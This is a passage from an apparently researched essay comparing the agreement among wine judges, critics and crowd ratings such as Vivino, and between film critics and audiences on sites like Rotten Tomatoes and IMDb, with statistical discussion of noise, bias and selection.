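Inconsistent judging alone probably does not explain why gold medals at different competitions are independent. If scores at two competitions were normally distributed and had a correlation of just 0.34, a gold at one would raise a wine's chance of a gold at the other from 9% to about 22%. Hodgson raised the possibility that wineries send different samples to different events. Judges on the same panel may also agree partly because they taste the same wines in the same order, and that agreement would not carry over to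 a competition with a different line-up.

Joe Roberts, a wine educator, offered a third explanation in the Los Angeles Times. He said competitions differ widely in their design and in their judges' skill, so a meaningful gold from a good competition looks random when Hodgson pools it with the rest. This could be true of one or two competitions, but good competitions should agree with one another, so if there were many of them, more wines would have won several golds than chance predicts. Roberts' point also doesn't explain the inconsistency at the California State Fair, which was a single competition.

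Robert Small, chairman of the Los Angeles County Fair's wine contest, called the conclusion that everything is chance "hogwash" and said his contest's judges were winemakers and others skilled at judging quality. Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, was not surprised by Hodgson's results. She said competition judges had too little training in sensory perception to give repeatable evaluations. They disagree partly about what counts as expertise, since someone who knows a great deal about making wine may still be unable to score the same wine consistently.

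### Published critics agree more closely

Critics who publish their ratings seem to agree with each other more than competition judges do. *Is There Consensus Among Wine Quality Ratings of Prominent Critics?* (Ashton, 2013) compared six critics' ratings of red Bordeaux from the 2004 to 2010 vintages, concentrating on wines that all six had rated. Luxen extended the analysis to the 2011 to 2016 vintages and contrasts Ashton's work with earlier research that found low self-consistency and low consensus. The average correlation between critics in the Vivino comparison, about 0.57, is also well above the 0.34 for judges.

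*An Analysis of Wine Critic Consensus* (Stuen, Miller and Stone, 2015) examined ratings of 853 wines from Washington and California in four American publications: Wine Spectator, Wine Enthusiast, Wine Advocate and International Wine Cellar. Correlations between most pairs of publications were moderately high, similar to those Ashton found for Bordeaux. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the wines, gave similar results.

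Agreement between publications varied with the grape variety and was very low for some pairs. According to the working paper quoted by Portugal Premium, Wine Enthusiast diverged most from the others. A low correlation cannot show whether its reviewers scored more erratically or consistently looked for something different in wine. Finding out would require the same reviewers to taste the same wines again.

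The correlations may understate how far critics agree, because magazines don't publish all their scores. In 2009, Wine Advocate published only ratings of 85 or above, and one of its reviewers estimated that 60–67% of the wines he sampled that year reached that score, according to Northwest Wine Report (2009). Leaving out the lowest-rated wines removes many of the cases on which critics would most easily agree. If two critics' scores were normally distributed and had a correlation of 0.70 across all the wines, keeping only the top 65% on one critic's scores would reduce the correlation to about 0.55.

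### Why panels and critics get different results

In their working paper, Stuen and colleagues call greater experience the "optimistic and conventional" explanation for the critics' closer agreement. Critics may have had more practice at evaluating and comparing wines. They may also work in better conditions. A competition judge with 30 wines in a flight has little time for each, and palate fatigue and the order of the wines can affect the scores. The Los Angeles County Fair's contest received about 3,600 entries in one year. A critic who writes reviews has more freedom to taste slowly and return to a wine before scoring it.

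The range of quality among the wines probably affects agreement too. Wineries pay to enter competitions ($75 a wine at Los Angeles), so they presumably hold back wines they think have no chance of a medal. If most of the entries are respectable, a small scoring error can change their order. Critics who cover Bordeaux rate both modest and famous estates, and larger differences in quality are easier to agree about. This explanation works less well for the American magazines, two of which concentrated on expensive wine and still agreed with Wine Spectator.

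Critics might also agree because they see the same labels. Reviewers who know the price, the winemaker or another critic's score may move towards the expected rating, and so give similar scores without having tasted the same qualities in the wine. Stuen and colleagues tested this by comparing publications with different policies on blind tasting. They found that critics who saw the labels agreed no more with one another than with Wine Spectator, which relied more heavily on blind tasting. Agreement among the critics who saw labels should have been higher if the labels were responsible.

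This evidence against the label explanation is useful but limited, because four publications make only six pairs, and three of those include Wine Enthusiast, the outlier. A small effect of labels could easily have gone unnoticed in the other three pairs.

### Parker, Robinson and the 2003 Château Pavie

Repeated tasting would not resolve some disagreements between critics. Smith (2019), in *Getting More Out of Wine*, describes a famous one over the 2003 Château Pavie, a red wine from Bordeaux's Right Bank. The summer of 2003 was hot, and many of the region's wines were unusually rich and high in alcohol. Robert Parker scored the Pavie in the high nineties out of 100, but the English critic Jancis Robinson considered it flawed, mainly because it was not typical of a Right Bank Bordeaux.

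Robinson was judging the wine on typicity, the term wine professionals use for how well a wine represents its place of origin. A critic who values typicity can notice the same richness as Parker and count it against the wine. In that case, neither critic has made a tasting error, and a second glass probably wouldn't change either's mind. Averaging their scores wouldn't help either, because the result would suggest a middling wine, which matches neither critic's judgment.

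Comparing experts' self-consistency with their consensus helps show how much of their disagreement comes from stable differences in standards. It is a better guide than a single well-known quarrel, which people remember because it was extreme. If critics agree with themselves much more than they agree with one another, their standards are stable but different. If the two figures are similar, most of the disagreement is noise. Dividing Ashton's consensus of 0.34 by the illustrative self-consistency of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.68 between two judges' stable preferences. Such judges would have much in common, but some of their differences would remain however often they repeated the tasting.

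### Noise and the gap between experts and other drinkers

Noise in expert scores can explain why a drinker's or a crowd's scores correlate weakly with those of one competition judge. It explains much less when researchers average the scores of several published critics. If the correlation between critics is 0.57, the average of six would have a reliability of about 0.89 and a correlation of about 0.94 with a noise-free crowd of identical tastes. If the observed correlation is far lower, there must be another cause, perhaps noise in the crowd's scores or a real difference between the groups. Noise is also a poor explanation for the opposite price slopes of Goldstein's trained and untrained tasters.

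The evidence that wine judges are unreliable does not justify dismissing expert opinion altogether or treating every opinion about wine as equally valid, though Smith describes how reports of it encouraged some people to do so. Critics' scores are correlated with one another, which would not happen if they contained only noise. Yet agreement does not prove that experts are right, because they can share an error. Smith recounts an experiment by Morrot and colleagues in which experts and novices described the smell of a white wine. A week later they were given the same wine with an odourless red dye in it, and both groups described it in terms that suit red wine.

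Smith attributes the gap between experts and novices to their different aims. Novices mostly ask themselves whether they like a wine, while experts try to work out how well made it is. He cites studies in which novices perceived differences between wines as well as experts did, although the novices didn't know this, so the gap need not come from a less sensitive palate. If he is right, making experts perfectly consistent would not close it. A critic who marked down the 2003 Pavie every time for being untypical would still be a poor guide for someone who just wants a rich red wine.

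## Wine scores given with the label and price in view

People who rate a wine on Vivino have normally seen the label, and many of them know what the bottle cost. Both can change a person's score of the same wine. If the label and price also shift critics' scores in the same direction, the tastes of crowds and critics will seem more alike than they are. Researchers have measured how this information affects scores by serving people one wine several times and changing only what the drinkers believe about it.

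### The same wine at different prices

Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, served three wines to 20 volunteers inside a brain scanner. The volunteers believed they were tasting five wines at five prices, because two of the wines were served at both a true and a false price. The same wine could be presented at $5 on one sip and $45 on another. Volunteers found a wine more pleasant when they thought it cost more. When they tasted the wines again eight weeks later without prices, they reported no differences in pleasantness.

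The volunteers may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, a problem called experimenter demand, which the team acknowledges. The scans partly address this, since people can't easily change their brain activity to please researchers. A higher stated price increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that, according to Plassmann and colleagues, many researchers think encodes how pleasant an experience is. But the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the wine tasted better. *How context alters value* (Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues, 2017) describes the brain's valuation system, which overlaps with this area, as encoding both expected and experienced value, so the scans could partly show volunteers looking forward to an expensive wine.

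Schmidt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 people, who also rated the wines blind a week after the scan. The average rating was 5.03 in the blind tasting, 4.19 when the price was €3 and 5.21 when it was €18. Compared with the blind tasting, the low price lowered the rating by about 0.8 of a point, while the high price raised it by about 0.2, which is less than its standard error of 0.30. It made no difference whether participants had to pay for the wine.

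The low price may have had a smaller effect than it appears to, because the baseline rating of 5.03 came from a blind tasting outside the scanner. In the scanner, participants drank 1.25 ml at a time through a tube. If that makes wine less enjoyable, a blind rating there would have been lower, and the effects of the two prices would have been closer in size.

Goldstein (2020), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, looked for the same effect without giving anyone a false price, because economists generally disapprove of deceiving the people in their experiments. He poured 53 people, mostly economics students and professors at Berkeley, two glasses each of the same white wine, one from a bottle with its label and price tag showing and the other from a bottle in a paper bag. Only 26% of the 35 people who received a $5 wine preferred the glass from the visible bottle, compared with 59% of the 18 who received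 a $50 wine.

Goldstein concludes that a low price hurts a wine more than a high price helps it, and he compares this to people feeling losses more keenly than gains. The sample is too small to establish this difference. The low price moved preferences 24 points from an even split and the high price moved them 9 points, but the standard error of the 15-point difference is about 14 points. The amounts people said they would pay even suggest the opposite, since the visible $50 tag added an average of $4.78 to their offers, while the visible $5 tag took off only $2.19. Goldstein also points out that tasters could not answer "no preference", and that he revealed the label and the price together, so either could have caused the effect.

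*Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021) reports the 140-person tasting mentioned earlier, which took place in a more natural setting, at a stand during a public open night at the University of Basel. Visitors tasted three Italian red wines that cost 10, 32 and 65 Swiss francs (a franc was worth about a dollar). Each visitor received six small glasses in random order, with each wine served once with a price and once without. The middle wine always carried its true price. The cheapest was labelled with either its true price or a false one of 40 francs, and the most expensive with either its true price or a false one of 16. Visitors rated each glass from 1 to 6 for pleasantness and for intensity.

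Raising the price of the cheap wine made it more pleasant, but lowering the price of the expensive wine had no detectable effect. This reverses the imbalance that Schmidt and Goldstein reported, possibly because people compare a price with what they normally pay. Goldstein's tasters usually spent around $15 on a bottle, so $5 would have seemed very cheap to them, and €3 would probably seem cheap to most people. By that standard, 16 francs is ordinary and 40 is high. The study could also have missed a modest effect. About 70 visitors saw each price for the expensive wine, and ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points, so the two averages would have had to differ by about half a point to be distinguishable from chance.

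Visitors found the wines about as pleasant with correct prices, the kind Vivino users mostly see, as with no prices. This suggests that the large effects in the scanner depended partly on the setting, where volunteers knew almost nothing about the wine except its price, which researchers had sometimes made badly misleading. Expert reviews can also shape expectations. Werner and colleagues cite an experiment by Chocarro and Cortiñas (2013) in which drinkers rated wines higher after seeing a positive expert review and lower after a negative one. That effect would directly bring crowd scores closer to critics' scores.

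### White wine dyed red

A wine's appearance can also create expectations. *The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001) reports the dyed-wine experiment that Smith recounts. The participants were 54 undergraduates studying oenology, the science of winemaking, at the University of Bordeaux. Smith describes them as experts and novices, but the experiment had no separate expert and novice groups.

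Morrot and colleagues began with four collections of published and private tasting notes, about 15,000 in total, including 7,000 by Robert Parker. In all four, software that groups words by how often they occur together separated the vocabulary of red wine from that of white wine. Tasters mostly described red wines as smelling of red or dark things, such as cherries and blackcurrants, and white wines as smelling of pale or yellow things, such as honey and lemons. The wines may really smell like this, so the team needed an experiment to separate the effect of smell from that of colour.

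In the first session, each student listed words for the smells of a white and a red Bordeaux and marked which wine had each smell more strongly. A week later, the student received the same list in alphabetical order and two glasses of the white wine, one of which the researchers had dyed red, and again assigned each word to one of the two glasses. The students gave most of their red-wine words to the dyed white wine and largely stopped using their white-wine words for it.

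The forced choice makes this result less surprising. A student with "raspberry" on the list had to assign it to one of two nearly identical white wines, even if neither smelled of raspberry, and colour was the obvious way to decide. Asterisk's *Is Wine Fake?* adds that the researchers never asked whether the wine was red or white. *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red* (2022), which reports a later experiment with dyed wine, also criticises the forced choice and uses ratings instead.

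The dye may not have been entirely neutral either. Morrot and colleagues tested it by giving 50 other people six triangle tests each, using opaque glasses and red light. These tasters picked the odd glass 120 times out of 300, and the team concluded that people could not tell the wines apart. But guessing would produce about 100 correct answers on average, and would produce 120 or more less than 1% of the time. With the correction for guessing used earlier, the result suggests that people detected the dye in about one trial in ten. That is far too rare to explain the students' change of vocabulary, but it means the two glasses were not quite identical.

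Morrot and colleagues report that people who smell a wine without seeing it name its colour correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the students' mistake does not mean that red and white wine smell the same. The experiment with the students is good evidence that what people see affects the words they choose for a smell. It is only indirect evidence about crowd and critic scores, because the students did not rate the wine's quality or how much they liked it.

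### Vivino and eight critical sources

Unlike these experiments, the Bordeaux study compared a crowd with critics, using ratings from people who could see what they were drinking. In July 2020, Kopsacheilis and colleagues collected 79,648 Vivino ratings of 780 wines, the 2004 to 2016 vintages from 60 châteaux (estates). They kept the wines that at least three of their eight critical sources had scored, which left 39,035 ratings of 371 wines from 41 châteaux. Six of the sources were individual critics, and the other two, Decanter and the Wine Advocate, were publications that summarised the ratings of small groups.

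The last column below is the average of each source's correlations with the other seven, calculated from the matrix of correlations in the paper.

| Critical source | Wines also rated on Vivino | Correlation with Vivino | Average correlation with the other critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Advocate | 223 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Jeff Leve | 153 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| René Gabriel | 200 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Neal Martin | 189 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
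| Tim Atkin | 168 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| James Suckling | 208 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Jancis Robinson | 351 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Decanter | 360 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

All eight sources agreed more closely with their fellow critics than with Vivino's users, but the gap varied widely. Vivino's users agreed with the Wine Advocate almost as well as other critics did. They hardly agreed with Decanter, even though Decanter's average correlation with the other critics was ordinary. Erratic scoring is unlikely to explain this, because it would have lowered Decanter's correlation with the other critics too. Decanter's tasters and the other critics probably valued something that Vivino's users did not care about or could not yet taste.

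Smith reports that the scores wine enthusiasts post on CellarTracker also agreed more closely with the Wine Advocate's scores than with those on Jancis Robinson's website. The rank correlation was 0.58 with the Wine Advocate, across 9,919 Californian wines, and 0.42 with Robinson's website, across 1,099. This suggests that "the critics" is too broad a category for some purposes.

Smith argues that CellarTracker's users judge quality and don't just report what they like. The average user has rated 49 wines, and crowd and critic scores converge as the wines get better, which he thinks would be unlikely if people were recording personal preferences. But better wines are also likely to be more famous and expensive, and drinkers have the strongest expectations about those wines. These expectations could explain the convergence as easily as a shared standard of quality could.

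### Correcting the 0.40 for noise

Kopsacheilis and colleagues do not correct the 0.40 for noise in the critics' scores, but their data allow a rough estimate. The 28 correlations between pairs of critics range from 0.25 to 0.78, and their average of about 0.57 can again stand for the reliability of a single critic. If the Vivino averages are free of noise, the attenuation formula gives

0.40 / √0.57 ≈ 0.53

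The estimated correlation between the Vivino averages and the judgment that critics have in common is about 0.53, which means the two share about 28% of their variation. Removing the noise in the critics' scores raises the agreement only modestly.

The estimate counts lasting differences in taste between critics as noise, which is appropriate for comparing the crowd with critics in general but not with a single critic such as Robinson. It also assumes that errors are independent. It is therefore too high if the crowd and the critics both raise their scores for a famous château, and too low if only the critics share errors, perhaps because they tasted the same poor barrel samples.

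Vivino averages contain some noise. If a single rating had a reliability of only 0.05, the average for the median wine, which had 73 ratings, would have a reliability of about 0.79. Correcting for this noise would raise the correlation to 0.59.

The unequal numbers of wines matter less. Pairs of critics had between 44 and 340 wines in common. Weighting each correlation by its number of wines lowers the Vivino average to 0.37 and the critics' to 0.55, and the corrected figure becomes 0.50. Under any of these assumptions, noise leaves a substantial difference between the crowd and the critics unexplained.

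### What the weather shows

Kopsacheilis and colleagues also estimated the size of the weather effects described earlier. An extra degree Celsius between April and August raised Vivino averages by 0.63 of a standard deviation, or about 0.15 of a star, and critics' scores by 0.83 of a standard deviation. Estimated scores were lower for the wettest August than for the driest, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation on Vivino and 0.3 among critics.

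Critics and drinkers also gave lower scores to wines from years with a hot September. Earlier research had mostly found that heat improves wine in cool regions like Bordeaux, but Kopsacheilis and colleagues suggest that global warming may now be damaging grapes late in the season.

These results are less secure than a sample of 371 wines suggests, because all the wines from one year had the same weather. The equation used six variables (four weather measurements, the square of one of them, and a time trend) to describe only 13 seasons. Six random variables would, on average, explain half of the variation among 13 vintage averages. The directions of the effects are better evidence than the percentages of variation explained, because research on grape growing had already predicted most of those directions.

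Drinkers' and critics' scores vary with the weather in similar ways, but this isn't separate evidence from their agreement about vintages. If both groups preferred 2005 to 2013, their scores would show similar relationships with whatever the weather was in those years. The relationship with weather does give a reason to think that the shared preference has something to do with the grapes.

### Drinking now and judging for later

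Vivino ratings rose as the wine aged in all 13 vintages, which suggests that drinkers did not fully allow for how a young wine would improve. Critics, who were scoring barrel samples on their potential, apparently did. Kopsacheilis and colleagues had no later scores from their critics, but they cite an analysis by the Global Wine Score team (2017), which found that critics' average revision to their barrel scores in later years was zero or slightly negative. If critics had ignored the benefits of ageing, they would have had to raise their scores as the wines matured.

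This difference in aims probably lowers the correlation between the two groups. Adjusted for weather, critics' scores rose by about 0.12 standard deviations with each newer vintage, while Vivino's fell by about 0.03. Between the 2004 and 2016 vintages, that is a rise of 1.4 standard deviations for the critics and a fall of about 0.4 for the crowd. The downward trend on Vivino disappeared once Kopsacheilis and colleagues accounted for the wine's age when people drank it.

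The rise with age has other possible causes. Vivino's users may have become more generous over the years, and for any one vintage, greater age always means a later review. A 2005 wine, for example, was seven years old in 2012 and twelve in 2017. If growing generosity were the only cause, a year's difference in vintage would have the same effect as a year's difference in age, because a newer vintage drunk at the same age is reviewed later. If only ageing mattered and the vintages were otherwise equally good, the vintage year would have no effect. The estimates for the full set of 780 wines are 0.13 for age and 0.07 for vintage year, about halfway between these possibilities. People who keep a bottle for twelve years may also be more enthusiastic about Bordeaux than people who open it after four.

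Even so, the explanation is plausible. It leads Kopsacheilis and colleagues to suggest using the critics' scores to choose a wine as a long-term investment and the Vivino average to choose one for a dinner party that night. This advice makes sense even if both scores are right, because critics and Vivino users are answering different questions.

### Whether reputation explains the agreement

Drinkers and critics might also agree because they have heard the same things about the famous châteaux. The weather results rule out part of this explanation. Kopsacheilis and colleagues gave each château its own baseline in the equation, so they were comparing vintages of the same wine. Fame hardly changes from year to year, so it cannot explain why a château's scores fell after a wet August.

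But vintages have reputations too, and the year is printed on the label. The winemaking consultant Stéphane Derenoncourt called the 2013 harvest a "war against nature", and wine journalists have praised the 2005 vintage lavishly. A Vivino user who has read that 2013 was a disaster might give a 2013 wine a lower rating without tasting any effect of the weather.

The correlation of 0.40 does not control for a château's fame, because it compares wines from different châteaux. One way to test for fame's influence would be to subtract each château's average from both sets of scores and correlate what remains. If the correlation fell close to zero, that would suggest the crowd and critics agree about which châteaux are good but not about which of their vintages are. It would not show whether fame or quality explains the agreement, since a famous château may have earned its reputation by making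 better wine.

Vivino's users agreed less with Decanter than with the other sources, which is some evidence against a very large effect. If drinkers and critics were mainly repeating the châteaux's reputations, agreement should have been about the same, unless Decanter's tasters didn't know which wines they were tasting. The rise in Vivino ratings with age is also hard to attribute to the label, which stays the same, although an older bottle may cost more. The experiments suggest that expectations could still account for some of the 0.40, but they cannot show how much because they changed a wine's price or colour, not the name of its château.

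### Prices and competition medals

Oczkowski and Pawsey (2019) and Bazen, Cardebat and Dubois (2023) compared community and expert ratings by their relationship with wine prices. Kopsacheilis and colleagues cite both studies and conclude that crowd ratings are becoming more influential. Cunev (2025) writes in *Crowdsourced the assessment of wine rating* that consumer ratings can now rival or exceed professional ones in their effect on prices.

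A close relationship with price is weak evidence that a crowd score measures quality. A high rating may allow a seller to charge more, but a high price may also lead drinkers to give a higher rating, as it did for the cheap wine in Basel. Vivino users rate a wine after the seller has set its price, so the price can always influence the rating. Critics' barrel scores are less open to this problem when they are published before the wine goes on sale.

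Cunev's study compared Vivino averages with medals from 1,035 competitions held since 2020. He converted each wine's medals into a score out of 100, giving more weight to prestigious competitions, and matched about 85,000 wines with their Vivino ratings. The correlations were low, ranging from 0.38 for South Africa to 0.03 for Georgia, with France at 0.18 and the United States at 0.14. Cunev also calculated a coefficient that detects any kind of relationship, not only a linear one. For France it was 0.49, which would imply a strong but curved relationship, although he judged from the graphs that it was roughly linear.

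Cunev considers crowd ratings reliable partly because wines with high Vivino scores seldom did badly in competitions. Among 1,218 South African reds, 163 scored above 90 both on Vivino and for medals, while only 21 scored above 90 on Vivino and below 80 for medals. But a wine needed at least one medal to enter the study, and in Cunev's worked examples even a silver medal is worth 88 or 89 points, so few wines could have scored below 80 for medals, regardless of their Vivino scores.

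The correlations are low partly because wines that won nothing are missing and gold and silver medals make up nearly two-thirds of the awards, so the medal scores vary little. Competition judges are also inconsistent, which would lower the correlations further. The 0.18 for France is therefore weak evidence that French wine drinkers and competition judges want different things. It covers French wine of every kind, so it cannot be compared directly with the 0.40 for red Bordeaux.

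## Why critic and audience scores for films differ

Film review sites publish crowd and critic scores side by side, and the two often differ. Some of the difference comes from the sites' different rules for calculating scores, not from taste. Two groups could give a film exactly the same marks and end up with very different published scores.

### How the sites turn reviews into numbers

The best-known critic score is Rotten Tomatoes' Tomatometer, the percentage of approved critics' reviews that are positive. Rotten Tomatoes calls a film Fresh if at least 60% of its reviews are positive and Rotten if fewer are. To be Certified Fresh, a film needs a score of at least 75%, five reviews from "Top Critics", and at least 80 reviews in total for a wide release or 40 for a limited or streaming one.

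There is no fixed cutoff between a positive review and a negative one. According to Rotten Tomatoes' *Frequently Asked Questions* page, some critics submit their own reviews and label them Fresh or Rotten, while the site's curators read and label the rest. Two reviews that give a film 3 out of 5 can get different labels if one critic leaned towards liking it and the other towards disliking it. Jason Gorber, a Toronto critic interviewed for Global News' *Movies are scoring higher and higher on Rotten Tomatoes* (2021), counts anything he grades C+ or better as Fresh, but other critics may set a higher or lower cutoff.

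The site's crowd score, the Popcornmeter, is the percentage of users who gave the film at least 3.5 stars out of 5. Three stars from a viewer therefore always count against a film, while three stars from a critic may count in its favour. If ten critics and ten viewers all gave a film 3 out of 5, the site could in principle show 100% for the critics and 0% for the audience.

Rotten Tomatoes shows neither score until a film has enough reviews, and the minimum depends on how much the film is expected to earn. According to the site's *Introducing the Verified Hot Audience Badge*, a film expected to earn $120 million or more in the United States needs 40 critics' reviews and 500 verified audience reviews. One expected to earn less than $60 million needs only 10 critics' reviews. "Verified" means that the reviewer bought a ticket through Fandango, the ticket seller that owns Rotten Tomatoes.

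The Metascore is a weighted average of critics' reviews, not a count of the positive ones. Metacritic staff convert each critic's mark to a scale from 0 to 100, and choose a number themselves if the critic gave none. More respected critics and publications count for more, but Metacritic does not disclose the weights (*Can you tell me how each of the different critics are weighted*, 2023). For films, the company also grades on a curve, which usually pushes high averages higher and low ones lower.

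IMDb calculates a film's rating from its users' votes on a scale from 1 to 10. The rating is not a simple average, because IMDb uses an undisclosed method to limit the influence of suspicious voting. Stephen Follows, who writes about film data, compared the official ratings with the underlying votes in *How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score* (2026) and found that the official rating was lower than the simple average for almost four films in five.

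Counting positive reviews and averaging marks can rank the same two films in opposite orders. In this invented example, each film has ten reviews, and all the critics who gave 3 out of 5 labelled their reviews Fresh:

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Ten of 3/5 | Five of 5/5 and five of 2/5 |
| Positive reviews | 100% | 50% |
| Average mark out of 100 | 60 | 70 |

Film A scores much higher on the Tomatometer, but Film B has the higher average rating. The Tomatometer shows the percentage of critics who thought a film worth seeing, while the average also reflects how much they liked it. Film A is a safer choice for someone who only wants to avoid a bad film, but Film B offers an even chance of an excellent one. Film A's 100% also depends on how the critics labelled their reviews, since it would have been 0% if they had labelled the same ten reviews Rotten.

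Percentages also magnify small differences between films. Suppose critics' marks for a film are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, and any mark above 60 counts as positive. A film with an average mark of 60 would score 50% on the Tomatometer, and one with an average of 70 would score 75%. Rotten Tomatoes also publishes an average rating, but readers have to click on the main score to see it.

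### Whether the divide is growing

In August 2022, Lucas Shaw wrote in a Bloomberg newsletter that critics and fans had never disagreed more about films. According to McMahon's *What does the growing divide on Rotten Tomatoes mean?* (2022), Shaw based this on the ten biggest films of each year over about two decades. Their average audience score stayed close to 80%, while their average critic score fell.

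James McMahon replied with a much larger sample of 7,350 films released between 1930 and 2022. He left out films with fewer reviews than the median, because thousands of films on Rotten Tomatoes have only a few. On average, critics in this sample gave higher scores than audiences did. The gap widened after 2010, so if either group had tired of recent films, it seemed to be audiences.

McMahon then sorted each year's films from 2000 onwards into ten groups by American box office. In the highest-earning group, audiences gave higher scores than critics, as Shaw had found. In the two lowest-earning groups, critics gave higher scores than audiences by a similar amount. In one extreme case, *Bad Boys II* scored 23% with critics and 78% with audiences.

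Selecting films by box office can make average critic and audience scores differ even if the two groups are equally generous overall. Films become hits partly because audiences like them, so a list of hits includes a disproportionate number of films that audiences liked. Suppose critic and audience scores both average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and box office has a correlation of 0.4 with audience scores but only 0.1 with critics' scores. If all three are normally distributed, the top tenth of films by box office will average about 74 with audiences and 64 with critics, while the bottom tenth will average about 46 with audiences and 56 with critics.

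This explains why Shaw found a gap but not why it grew. This kind of selection would produce the same gap every year unless box office became more closely tied to audience taste or less closely tied to critics' taste. McMahon's explanation is that franchise films account for a growing share of tickets, partly because they fill so many screens. If so, Shaw was right about blockbusters but wrong to generalise from them to all films. His sample is still more relevant for people who see only a few big films a year. His headline is harder to defend, because McMahon found more disagreement around 2004 and 2005 than in 2022.

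McMahon's sample also has a selection problem. Critics review blockbusters whether or not they expect to like them, but a small film probably gets many reviews only if critics take an interest in it. By requiring a minimum number of reviews, McMahon may have kept the small films that critics liked and dropped many they would have disliked. The 3.5-star line could also have lowered his audience scores relative to the critics' if it applied when he collected his data, but it would not readily explain why the gap changes direction with box office.

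In *Are film critics losing sync with audiences?*, Follows compared Metascores with IMDb ratings for 10,449 films released in American cinemas between 2000 and 2019. The correlation was strong, but it fell fairly steadily over the two decades. Critics and audiences agreed most about extremely good films. They also ranked genres in much the same order, with documentaries, historical films and biographies near the top and horror films and thrillers near the bottom. Relative to each group's average, audiences rated action, thriller and science fiction films higher than critics did, while critics rated westerns, historical films and documentaries higher.

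Follows attributes part of the falling correlation to changes in which films reach cinemas. Of the four genres that divided critics and audiences most, three had become more common. Low-budget films had also become more common, and the two groups increasingly disagreed about them, for reasons he could not identify. Small films get fewer reviews, so their critic averages are noisier, but this effect is probably too weak to explain the growing disagreement. If one critic's marks have a reliability of 0.4, the averages of ten and forty critics have reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.96. Assuming noise-free IMDb ratings, a true correlation of 0.80 would then appear as 0.75 with ten critics and 0.79 with forty, according to the attenuation formula. Another possible explanation is votes from the cast, the crew and their friends, because a few dozen of them affect the rating of a film with 700 votes far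 more than that of a film with 700,000.

Stat Significant's *Is Rotten Tomatoes Still Reliable?* (2025) found that average critic and audience scores on the site moved together from year to year until 2016, when critics' scores began to climb and the two diverged. Shaw found nearly the opposite, with critics becoming harsher, but both findings can be true because Shaw looked only at the biggest hits. The sudden break in 2016 is also consistent with the steady decline Follows found, since he measured the correlation between critic and audience scores, not the gap between them.

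### Who chooses to see and rate a film

Critics and audiences both self-select, but in different ways. McMahon points out that critics watch films for work, including festival films and advance copies from distributors, while audiences mostly see what their local cinema is showing. On Rotten Tomatoes, the highest-earning films receive around four times as many audience ratings as the lowest-earning ones, while critics' reviews are spread more evenly.

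Audience members also choose whether to post a rating, while critics usually have to review the films they are assigned. *A Statistical Measure of a Population's Propensity to Engage in Post-Purchase Online Word-of-Mouth* compared 1,392 critics' reviews with 63,889 reviews by Yahoo Movies users for 104 films released in 2002. The two groups' average ratings were very similar, but most critics used the middle of the scale, while almost half of the users' ratings were the highest possible and 18% were the lowest. Amazon's book ratings have the same J-shaped distribution as the users' ratings.

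Different sites also attract different crowds. Follows found a correlation of 0.80 between ratings on IMDb and Letterboxd, a site popular with film enthusiasts, for films with more than 1,000 votes on each. Holbrook and Addis found a higher correlation, 0.92, between critics and IMDb for films from 2000, though the samples are too different for a strict comparison. Critics who disagree with one site's users do not necessarily disagree with the public. Critics have also usually seen more films than almost anyone else, which may make them stricter, like the experienced users in the study by Bondi and colleagues.

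### Who counts as a critic

The meaning of a critic score changes when a site admits new critics. Rotten Tomatoes approves podcasters and YouTubers as well as newspaper writers, so some of its critics may not be experts. Stat Significant calculated that the average mainstream release gained 40 to 70 reviewers after Fandango bought the site in 2016. Many of the roughly 50 added outlets that Stat Significant examined looked like hobbies or sidelines, some of them on outdated blogging platforms.

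Stat Significant finds the timing suspicious, because a ticket seller benefits when films look good. Fandango's current owners are the media company Versant and, with a minority stake, Warner Bros. Joel Meares, then Rotten Tomatoes' editor-in-chief, told Global News that he had never felt pressure to raise the scores of its owners' films. The site also had another reason to add critics. *Knocked for Being White and Male, Rotten Tomatoes’ Critics Criteria Gets Overhauled* (Jenkins, 2018) reports that it changed its criteria in August 2018 after complaints that its critics were mostly white men. Over the next two years it added more than 825 critics, over half of them women, according to Global News. These additions came too late to start the divergence, which began in 2016, but they could have widened it.

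More critics do not raise a percentage unless the new ones are more generous, and they would have had to be extraordinarily generous to account for the whole increase. Global News found that the average Tomatometer score for wide releases rose from 46% in 2009 to 62% in 2019. Over the same period, the average number of reviews for the ten highest-earning films rose from 278 to 445. If the number of reviews grew in the same proportion for all wide releases, and the original critics' standards stayed the same, the newcomers would have had to like about 89% of the films:

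(445 × 0.62 − 278 × 0.46) / 167 ≈ 0.89

Metacritic provides a better test, because it relies mainly on traditional media organisations. Its average score for wide releases also rose, from 49 to 56. The Tomatometer's 16-point rise was larger, but it measures the percentage of reviews that are positive, which magnifies changes in opinion. Suppose individual reviews on Metacritic's scale are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, and those above 51 count as positive. In 2009, 46% would have been positive. If every review then rose by seven points, 60% would be positive, almost the same as the Tomatometer's 62%. The calculation is rough, partly because Metacritic curves its scores, but it suggests that a general rise in critics' marks could explain most of the increase even without new critics.

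Films may have improved, but IMDb users' ratings of wide releases rose much less than critics' scores, by only about 0.3 points out of 10. Changes in the profession may have made critics more lenient. Gorber told Global News that freelancers, who now write much of film criticism, may hesitate to attack a studio's films in case it stops inviting them to screenings. Danielle Solzman, another freelancer, said that death threats over an earlier review had made her too generous to *Wonder Woman 1984*. Meares suggested that specialised outlets play a part, because a writer for horror fans judges a horror sequel by what those fans want. Such a critic is partly predicting the audience's enjoyment, which should bring critic and audience scores closer together for that kind of film.

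Publicists may also influence which reviews appear first. Stat Significant cites a 2023 Vulture investigation, which reported that public relations firms court reviewers at small outlets to secure a Fresh label before a film opens. Stat Significant had no data to check this. These early reviews would affect the score less as more reviews came in, but the label might already be in the advertisements by then.

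### Films led by women

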